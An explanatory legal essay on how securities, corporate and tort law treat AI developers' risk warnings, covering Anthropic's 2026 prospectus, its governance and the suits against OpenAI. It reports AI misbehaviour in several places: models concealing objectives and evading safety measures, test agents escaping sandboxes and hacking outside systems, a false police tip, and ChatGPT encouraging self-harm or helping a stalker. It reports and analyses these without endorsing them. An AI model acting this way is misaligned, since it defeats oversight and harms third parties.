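Saying nothing can be safer for a company under Rule 10b-5, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil. It did not discuss a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, and its shares fell about 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. An investor argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court unanimously held that investors cannot use the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements to sue over a "pure omission", meaning silence that does not make anything the company said misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth, which the rule does cover, to the child telling them only that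 he had dessert.

The decision gives AI developers only limited protection. Item 105 makes it hard for a public company to avoid the subject of security, and once the company warns of possible breaches, leaving out one that has already happened can make the warning a misleading half-truth. The SEC can also enforce its own disclosure rules. Section 11 expressly covers facts that a company leaves out of a registration statement when a rule required them, so silence is riskier in a prospectus than in a quarterly report.

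Much of what AI developers tell the public is opinion, which the Court dealt with in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Justice Elena Kagan explained that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can lead to liability if

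- the speaker does not actually hold it,
- it contains a false fact, as in "we believe our televisions are the sharpest because of our patented technology" from a company with no patent, or
- the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

Her example of omitting facts about the basis for an opinion was a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

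By this test, Amodei's 25% estimate would be very hard to challenge, because he appears to believe it and investors know that nobody can calculate such a figure. A statement like "We believe our safeguards are effective" is much easier to challenge, because the company may have test results or staff warnings that contradict it.

### Do investors learn anything from risk factors?

Evidence suggests that risk factors are informative, although critics have long dismissed them as boilerplate. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that the kinds of risk they emphasized matched the ones they faced. *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) found that when a company increased the overall discussion of risk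 in its annual report, its share price tended to become more volatile and trading in its shares heavier. This suggests that investors noticed the disclosures, although some may have been reacting to the underlying trouble.

Specific warnings are more useful than vague ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured specificity by counting names, places, dates and amounts. When risk factors were more specific, the market reacted more strongly and analysts were better at judging how risky the company was. Investors still miss much of what companies disclose. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, found that shares in companies that substantially reworded their reports later returned up to 1.88 percentage points a month less than shares in companies that made few changes. Changes to the risk factors were among the most informative.

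The threat of lawsuits can discourage disclosure, as Ramakrishnan fears, but it can also encourage it. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that before the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks and updated the wording more often. But *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault long, generic risk factors. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to write such warnings, even though they help investors least.

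### AI risks in annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They found about 110,000 matches and checked a random 385 by hand, of which only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the search missed, so their counts are probably a little low.

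The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the growth after 2022. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may have been worried about competitors or hackers who use AI, and others may have been copying other companies' disclosures.

Two of the researchers classified 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies by the subject of the warning, and a sentence could fall into several categories. The companies were the ten largest listed American technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI and did so only as a risk.

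| Average number of sentences per report | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies new to AI risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Companies wrote mostly about new regulation, lawsuits and falling behind their competitors. When they discussed harm to society, they usually meant cyberattacks, fraud, privacy or unreliable systems. The large technology companies tended to blame misuse by third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues judged much of the language vague and hypothetical, but did not measure this systematically.

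They found no sentence about dangerous AI capabilities. The ten technology companies included Alphabet, whose AI chief Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Microsoft, whose chief technology officer had also signed it. Companies have to tell investors about threats to the business, but a lawyer might reasonably think that human extinction is not a distinctive reason to avoid Alphabet's shares. The sample is also small. Even so, senior figures at these companies had signed a warning that did not appear in the document where a misleading statement could have cost the companies money. Anthropic, which went public in 2026, took a different approach in its prospectus.

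### Who can sue

Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 protect people as buyers and sellers of shares. A Google+ user whose birth date leaked had no claim under either law unless they had also traded Alphabet's shares. Users had to rely on other laws. Robbins Geller's *Settlement of In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, an account by the law firm that represented the investors, puts the users' settlement at $7.5 million, and the investors received about 47 times that amount.

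Users sometimes do better than shareholders. Facebook agreed in 2022 to pay $725 million to settle its users' privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica and other data sharing, when its shareholders had recovered nothing in their securities case. States can win far larger sums. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that a jury found Meta had lied willfully 26 times about data privacy and other matters. A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. If that order survives any appeal, it will far exceed everything that investors have won in these two cases.

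Investors' losses are also a poor measure of the harm to everyone else. Suppose an AI developer assures investors that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, while hiding tests in which it did. If somebody then uses the model to kill a thousand people, shareholders can sue over the fall in the share price. The families of the dead cannot use securities law and would need another claim, such as negligence. However many people had died, the developer might owe its investors very little if the share price recovered quickly.

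When a company compensates its investors, the money comes from the company or its insurers, so people who still own the shares bear part of the cost. If the developer went bankrupt, the families would at least rank ahead of the defrauded shareholders, because federal bankruptcy law puts shareholders' fraud claims behind those of ordinary creditors.

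## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Unlike the companies that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sampled, Anthropic wrote about dangerous AI capabilities in its prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the public. It published the document on October 26, warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its public statements about AI risk could help people sue it.

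A little under 30% of the filing is about risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counts 93 pages out of 335, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) gives the full length as 240,000 words. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length therefore means little by itself, but the subject matter is more unusual.

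### How Anthropic worded the warning

The prospectus heavily qualifies its sentence on existential risk, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could endanger humanity if developers do not use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

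Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

The phrasing also has a legal advantage, because people have in fact raised concerns and nobody could sue Anthropic for saying so. The 1969 cigarette label similarly attributed its finding to the Surgeon General. But Anthropic went further than the cigarette makers by including its own staff among those with concerns. Anthropic's sentence gives no probability, although Amodei and Hubinger had both given one in public.

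Before the prospectus came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting its risk factors. The State of AI, a website, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. That was half right, because Anthropic named the danger openly but presented it among the things that could hurt its brand, finances and results.

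Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks AI poses to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. With Oxfam, he has built a register of 103 AI risks. He reports that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions that workers can lose their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to other people. His criticism applies as much to securities law as to Anthropic, since the SEC's rule requires companies to disclose only what makes their shares risky.

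### Weaker oversight and faster competition

Other passages are more specific and would probably help a plaintiff more than the sentence about humanity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, identifies several about Claude's role inside the company. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If Claude were misaligned, it could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models.

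Anthropic also acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that passes every alignment test, and the model then causes a disaster. The company would cite the tests as proof of reasonable care. A plaintiff could answer by reading the jury this passage, in which Anthropic had already warned that such measurements might become less reliable. The plaintiff would still have to show what else a careful developer would have done.

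Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Yet speed is central to its business plan, which Mowshowitz describes as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. Mowshowitz says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

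Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if Anthropic's global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but it will not slow down alone.

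Anthropic's spending commitments make slowing down even harder. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Fortune reported that a further filing on November 2 disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. To meet them, Anthropic needs fast-growing revenue, which probably requires new models.

A plaintiff alleging recklessness could use these passages together to argue that Anthropic knew its safeguards might fall behind and went ahead because its competitors would. Anthropic would reply that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. It also presents the share offering as a step toward reducing the risks. Whether this argument excuses a particular release would depend on which precautions were available and what they would have cost.

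### Warnings about things that had already happened

After the Alphabet and Facebook decisions, a company takes a legal risk when it describes a past event as a mere possibility. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have understood this, since several of the prospectus's warnings explicitly describe past events, including one about political criticism that Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

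| Subject | Anthropic's wording | Past event or possibility? |
|---|---|---|
| People defeating its safeguards | "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Both |
| Models giving meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons | "have demonstrated" such capabilities | Past event |
| Criminals using AI for cyberattacks | "have already conducted" them | Past event |
| Politicians criticizing its views | "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism | Both |
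| Losing the ability to measure alignment | "may decline" | Possibility |
| Misaligned models escaping its controls during internal use | "could" happen | Possibility |
| Opponents quoting its statements in court | "may be used against us" | Possibility |

In its most striking warning, Anthropic reported that its most capable models could already give meaningful assistance to somebody who wanted to build a weapon. It did not report that anyone had used them to build one. If someone does, Anthropic will find it very hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

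The warning that models could escape Anthropic's controls is the easiest to challenge. Anthropic had already announced that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and ABC News reports that they hacked three organizations. Philadelphia police officials had also said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July. A shareholder could therefore argue that the prospectus was misleading because it said this "could" happen when it already had.

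This claim would probably be weak. Anthropic had told the public about the hacking months before it sold any shares, while Alphabet kept its flaw secret. Earlier newspaper coverage did not protect Facebook, but Anthropic announced the incidents itself. A court would also read the sentence together with the concession that people had already circumvented Anthropic's safeguards.

### Candor as a legal risk

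Chakravorti also quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Ramakrishnan had worried that liability would discourage developers from talking about danger, and Anthropic was now telling investors that doing so carried legal risk. This happened in November, when four advocacy groups cited the prospectus itself in their complaint against the AI companies.

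The sentence is some evidence, though not strong, against the theory that warnings are free advertising. Anthropic's lawyers evidently saw a downside to the warnings, but lawyers drafting a prospectus have every reason to list any risk they can think of.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic also listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions as possible political consequences of its views. Some of this had already happened. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

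According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute is about limits on what customers may do with Claude, so it isn't evidence that warning of extinction is expensive. But Anthropic's conduct is a better signal of sincerity than a warning, because it gave up government business and kept to its position after the government retaliated. Anthropic told investors that it expects to continue its political advocacy.

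### Does the prospectus bind anyone?

Critics are right that the warnings do not oblige Anthropic to delay a model, reduce a risk or stop training. A company can publish 93 pages of risks and still take all of them. Bloomberg Law notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and nothing in a risk factor would prevent a company from using its warnings this way.

But a prospectus has legal consequences that an interview does not. Federal law requires the chief executive, the chief financial officer and a majority of the directors to sign the registration statement, which helps a plaintiff in a California court. The company plainly authorized the statement, so the state's narrower rule on employees' remarks is much less of an obstacle than it would be for Hubinger's post. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages also has to show that someone senior knew of the danger, and it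 is difficult for people who signed a description of the danger to deny knowing about it.

The warnings mostly protect Anthropic from lawsuits by investors, much as warning labels protected cigarette makers from lawsuits by smokers. A shareholder who loses money when a model causes a disaster will struggle to argue that Anthropic hid the possibility. But bystanders, who never accepted the risk, can use the same warnings against the company as evidence of what it knew.

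Until something goes wrong, whether Anthropic acts on its warnings is mostly up to the people who control it.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the main ones work:

- **Class A** is the stock on sale. Each share has one vote, but all of them together never have more than 49.9% of the vote.
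- **Class F** is a single share that the seven co-founders own through a company. It has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and no right to profits.
- **Class T** is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They use it to elect a majority of the board.
- **Class N** has the same economic rights as Class A but normally no votes. Its holders include Amazon and Google.

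Anthropic told public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Their votes matter mainly when most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F share's votes are then divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The Class F share ceases to exist if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days.

Founder control is common among technology companies. In Ritter's data, which Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns give investors some reason to accept weak voting rights, but they don't indicate whether founders will be careful with a dangerous technology.

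The trust looks like the strongest check. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

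In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement that management leave the decision to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees.

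Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so each pledge covers about $16 billion. The founders can revoke their pledges, and keeping them would not make any model safer. Giving the shares away would not weaken the founders' control either, because the Class F share keeps its votes however much of their other stock they give away.

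OpenAI has made a firmer commitment on this point. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Both powers are in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, so OpenAI can't abandon them without answering to someone outside the company.

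Formal powers can still fail when somebody uses them. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety. A board that tried to stop a profitable model would face at least as much resistance. Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the commercial company's board.

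### Who can enforce the public benefit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

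Members of the public can't sue to enforce Anthropic's stated public benefit, because under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in it. Directors also satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Releasing a risky model to keep up with competitors would often pass that test.

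Only shareholders can bring a claim under the balancing requirement, and section 367 sets a minimum holding. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock or, if the company is listed, the lower of 2% or $2 million worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% would have been $35 billion. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Listing therefore made Anthropic's duty to the public far easier to enforce, at least for a moderately wealthy shareholder or a pension fund.

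The shareholder would still find it difficult to win because the standard is so lenient toward directors. The shareholder would probably need evidence that the directors had ignored the danger altogether or had a personal interest in the decision. The prospectus makes it harder to prove that they ignored the danger, because it shows that the company considered it.

Delaware also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. Readers could judge whether Anthropic's safety work was effective from the number of serious incidents per million hours of use, for example, but not from a count of safety researchers.

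### The Comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic in October to pause its offering until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The pension funds he oversees serve more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August, according to *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) from 金融界, a Chinese financial news site.

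Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. In his letter, Levine wrote that the same caution should apply to the timing of Anthropic's share sale, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). He also raised a concern more conventional for a pension official, that a catastrophic accident after the listing would hurt the share price.

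New York City's comptroller had very little leverage. The city had invested less than $10 million in Anthropic, about 0.003% of the money he oversees, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic contacted him after receiving the letter.

On October 15 Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access Anthropic's staff have. Amodei had proposed outside auditors in September, and Altman and Musk had supported the idea, so it would be wrong to credit Levine with METR's access.

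Levine repeated his warning on November 2 and added that the offering would weaken shareholders' rights (البيان, *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, 2026). The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks handling the offering, to postpone it. On November 10 the group urged prospective investors to be cautious. The shares began trading on November 19.

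Levine had already challenged SpaceX in a similar way. In May the NYC Comptroller (2026) published a joint letter with the heads of New York State's and California's public pension funds, which together with the city's managed more than $1 trillion. They objected that SpaceX's reported governance would be the most favorable to management ever in an American offering of that size. With Anthropic, Levine could also make an argument about safety based on the company's own statements.

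OpenAI's lawyers face the same drafting problem as Anthropic's did. Semafor reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's offering. If OpenAI's prospectus describes the danger more vaguely than Anthropic's did, investors will be able to compare it with Anthropic's wording and Altman's interviews.

### Why a high share price proves little

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press reported that they closed 17% higher on the first day, at about $97. Within a week they had fallen below the offer price, but Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above it, at around $120. Anthropic had been worth $965 billion in June, so its value rose by more than 80% during the months when its employees' warnings drew the most attention.

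We can't tell from a share price whether investors dismissed the warnings. Suppose one investor thinks a share will be worth $120 if all goes well, but sees a 25% chance of a disaster that wipes the company out. Another sees no danger but expects slower growth, and thinks the share will be worth $90. Both would pay $90, because 75% of $120 is $90.

Extinction has an even smaller effect on the choice between investments. With a 25% chance of extinction, a share and a government bond that would each pay $100 if humanity survives both have an expected payment of $75, so the risk gives an investor no reason to prefer the bond. Nor could an investor profit from extinction by betting against Anthropic's shares, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. Somebody who believed Amodei's most pessimistic estimate could therefore still sensibly buy the stock.

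Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares, however much damage Anthropic causes. A high share price could even reflect a belief that AI will be extremely powerful, which is also why many people fear it.

A better test would apply the method Dahiya and Yermack used on Liggett's confession to new information about danger, such as a report that a model had escaped its controls. The prospectus is a poor subject for such a test because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on October 26, and investors already knew most of the information about catastrophe in it.

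Axios had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public-benefit duties. They may have, but nobody can observe what an otherwise identical company without those duties would have been worth.

### What shareholders could recover

If the prospectus is misleading, investors who sue under Section 11 can count only their losses below the $83 offer price. Someone who bought at $97 on the first evening and sold at $80 during the dip lost $17 a share but could recover at most $3. An investor who bought at $83 and still held the shares on December 4 had no loss.

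The most Anthropic could owe under Section 11 for the base offering is therefore about $81 billion, the amount it raised. It would owe that much only if the shares became worthless because of something the prospectus misdescribed, and by then the company probably could not pay.

### Insurers

Insurers have a stronger reason than shareholders to take a small chance of disaster seriously. A shareholder gains if Anthropic does far better than expected, but an insurer earns only its premium and has to pay if a disaster happens. Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

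Unlike the nuclear companies, Anthropic has no special legal limit on its liability, so if its insurance ran out, victims could pursue it for everything it owns. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which is far more than any insurer would offer but would cover only about 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

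These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which may have no cover when a chatbot or automated agent harms somebody. They are weak evidence about extinction risk, since insurers also worry that a widely used model will make the same mistake everywhere and cause thousands of ordinary claims at once. But they could put pressure on developers. A hospital that can't insure itself against Claude's errors may ask Anthropic to accept the liability by contract, and buy from a competitor if Anthropic refuses.

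## Injury suits and state suits against OpenAI

OpenAI already faces dozens of the ordinary claims that insurers fear. In mid-October 2026, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counted around 80 injury and state suits against the company in the United States. Families say that ChatGPT drew people into delusion or suicide. State attorneys general say that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and California has also sued over experimental models that attacked another company's computers. Warnings of extinction have little bearing on the families' suits, but the states have begun to use them.

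### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired them. She argued that the app was badly designed and that the company had failed to warn families of a known danger, the kind of claim that asbestos workers had won.

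Character Technologies replied that its app was a service, not a product, and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also accepted that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had raised safety concerns about the underlying technology, and Conway let her pursue a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing.

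Conway decided only that the claims could proceed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design or the missing warnings caused Sewell's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. *Raine v. OpenAI* also combines design and failure-to-warn claims. The Raines alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

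OpenAI blamed misuse in its formal answer that November. It said Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The tobacco companies similarly used warnings to shift responsibility to the smoker. The argument is weaker against a 16-year-old in distress, especially if the product sometimes gave the right advice and then undermined it.

### Later plaintiffs

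Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, has brought several of the later cases. In its *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks of Ontario says that consumers got no warning and that his injury was the predictable result of deliberate design choices. The *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT talked a man out of seeking medical care after OpenAI had told the public that it could recognize medical crises. If that is right, the family can point to a false assurance, which helps its case more than a missing warning would.

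In October 2026 the group filed three more suits. One is for the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two are for adults who say months of conversations left them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026) expected all three to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a San Francisco proceeding in which one court manages many suits together. A decision there about what counts as a defect could affect dozens of plaintiffs.

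Some plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with a request for punitive damages. A widow has sued over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

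A duty to warn users does little to help bystanders like Doe and the widow, so their claims depend more on showing that OpenAI should have designed the product differently or acted on what it knew about a particular user.

### Extinction warnings in an injury trial

A company is normally responsible only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. When Altman says that AI could end the world, he does not acknowledge that a chatbot might encourage a lonely teenager to kill himself. The 377 flagged messages are much more useful to a lawyer for the Raines, as is OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the model Adam used. That report discussed the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally.

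In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate came six months after Adam died, so it can't prove what OpenAI knew at the time, but it would be powerful evidence in a case about a later death.

OpenAI would also try to keep the jury from hearing the remarks about extinction. Section 352 of California's Evidence Code lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. In a trial about one suicide, a recording of the chief executive predicting the end of the world would probably frighten jurors more than it would help them decide the case.

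General statements about risk can still hurt the speaker if they describe how the company operates. On the day Adam died, Altman told a conference that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". He was comparing present systems with much more dangerous future ones. Adam's father later quoted the remark to a Senate subcommittee and asked for whom the stakes were low. The Raines' lawyers read it as suggesting that OpenAI knowingly tested an unfinished product on the public.

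### The litigation against Meta

State attorneys general had already developed a way to sue technology companies over harm to young people. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. About 40 states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to keep children hooked while assuring the public that the apps were safe.

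The states relied heavily on consumer protection laws, which avoid much of the difficulty of an injury case. While a family has to prove that a product harmed a particular child, an attorney general suing for deception has to show that a company made statements likely to mislead consumers. The attorney general can also ask for a penalty for every violation and an order changing the company's conduct. Internal research that contradicts a public assurance is ideal evidence, as it was against the tobacco companies.

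Meta argued that it was protected by Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that the law blocked some of the states' claims about design, but she let the deception claims proceed. OpenAI has less to gain from Section 230 because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

In August 2026 Meta settled during a trial. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the agreement resolved claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune puts the settlement at $18 billion, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts it at $16.7 billion. Both figures are more than three times the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 fine over Facebook users' privacy.

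Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. This was in its interest, since a company that has to protect children at some cost to its business wants its rivals to bear the same cost.

### Florida sues OpenAI and Altman

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

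The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) follows the Meta model by contrasting OpenAI's marketing with the product's record. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and advertised it for help with farming, cooking and health. The state says OpenAI knew the product was dangerous and did not disclose in the advertisements that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "utter disregard for the risk to human life". It alleges that he himself chose which ChatGPT features to release. That allegation matters because a chief executive isn't automatically liable for everything his company does, and a plaintiff generally has to connect him to the wrongful decision.

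According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman sued by Florida AG over alleged exploitation of ChatGPT users*, the complaint alleges that users and bystanders could not avoid the harms because the defendants "take no effort to make the public aware of them". The harms in question are addiction, false medical advice and help for violent users. A parent would not have learned about any of these from a warning about superintelligence, which weakens the objection OpenAI could raise that Altman has spent years telling the public AI is dangerous.

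The first dispute was over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's privacy, and Florida asked for it to be returned to state court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on September 14 that the judge had granted Florida's request. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

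### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which act on their own over many steps, and reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. Without being told to, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they were looking for answers to the test.

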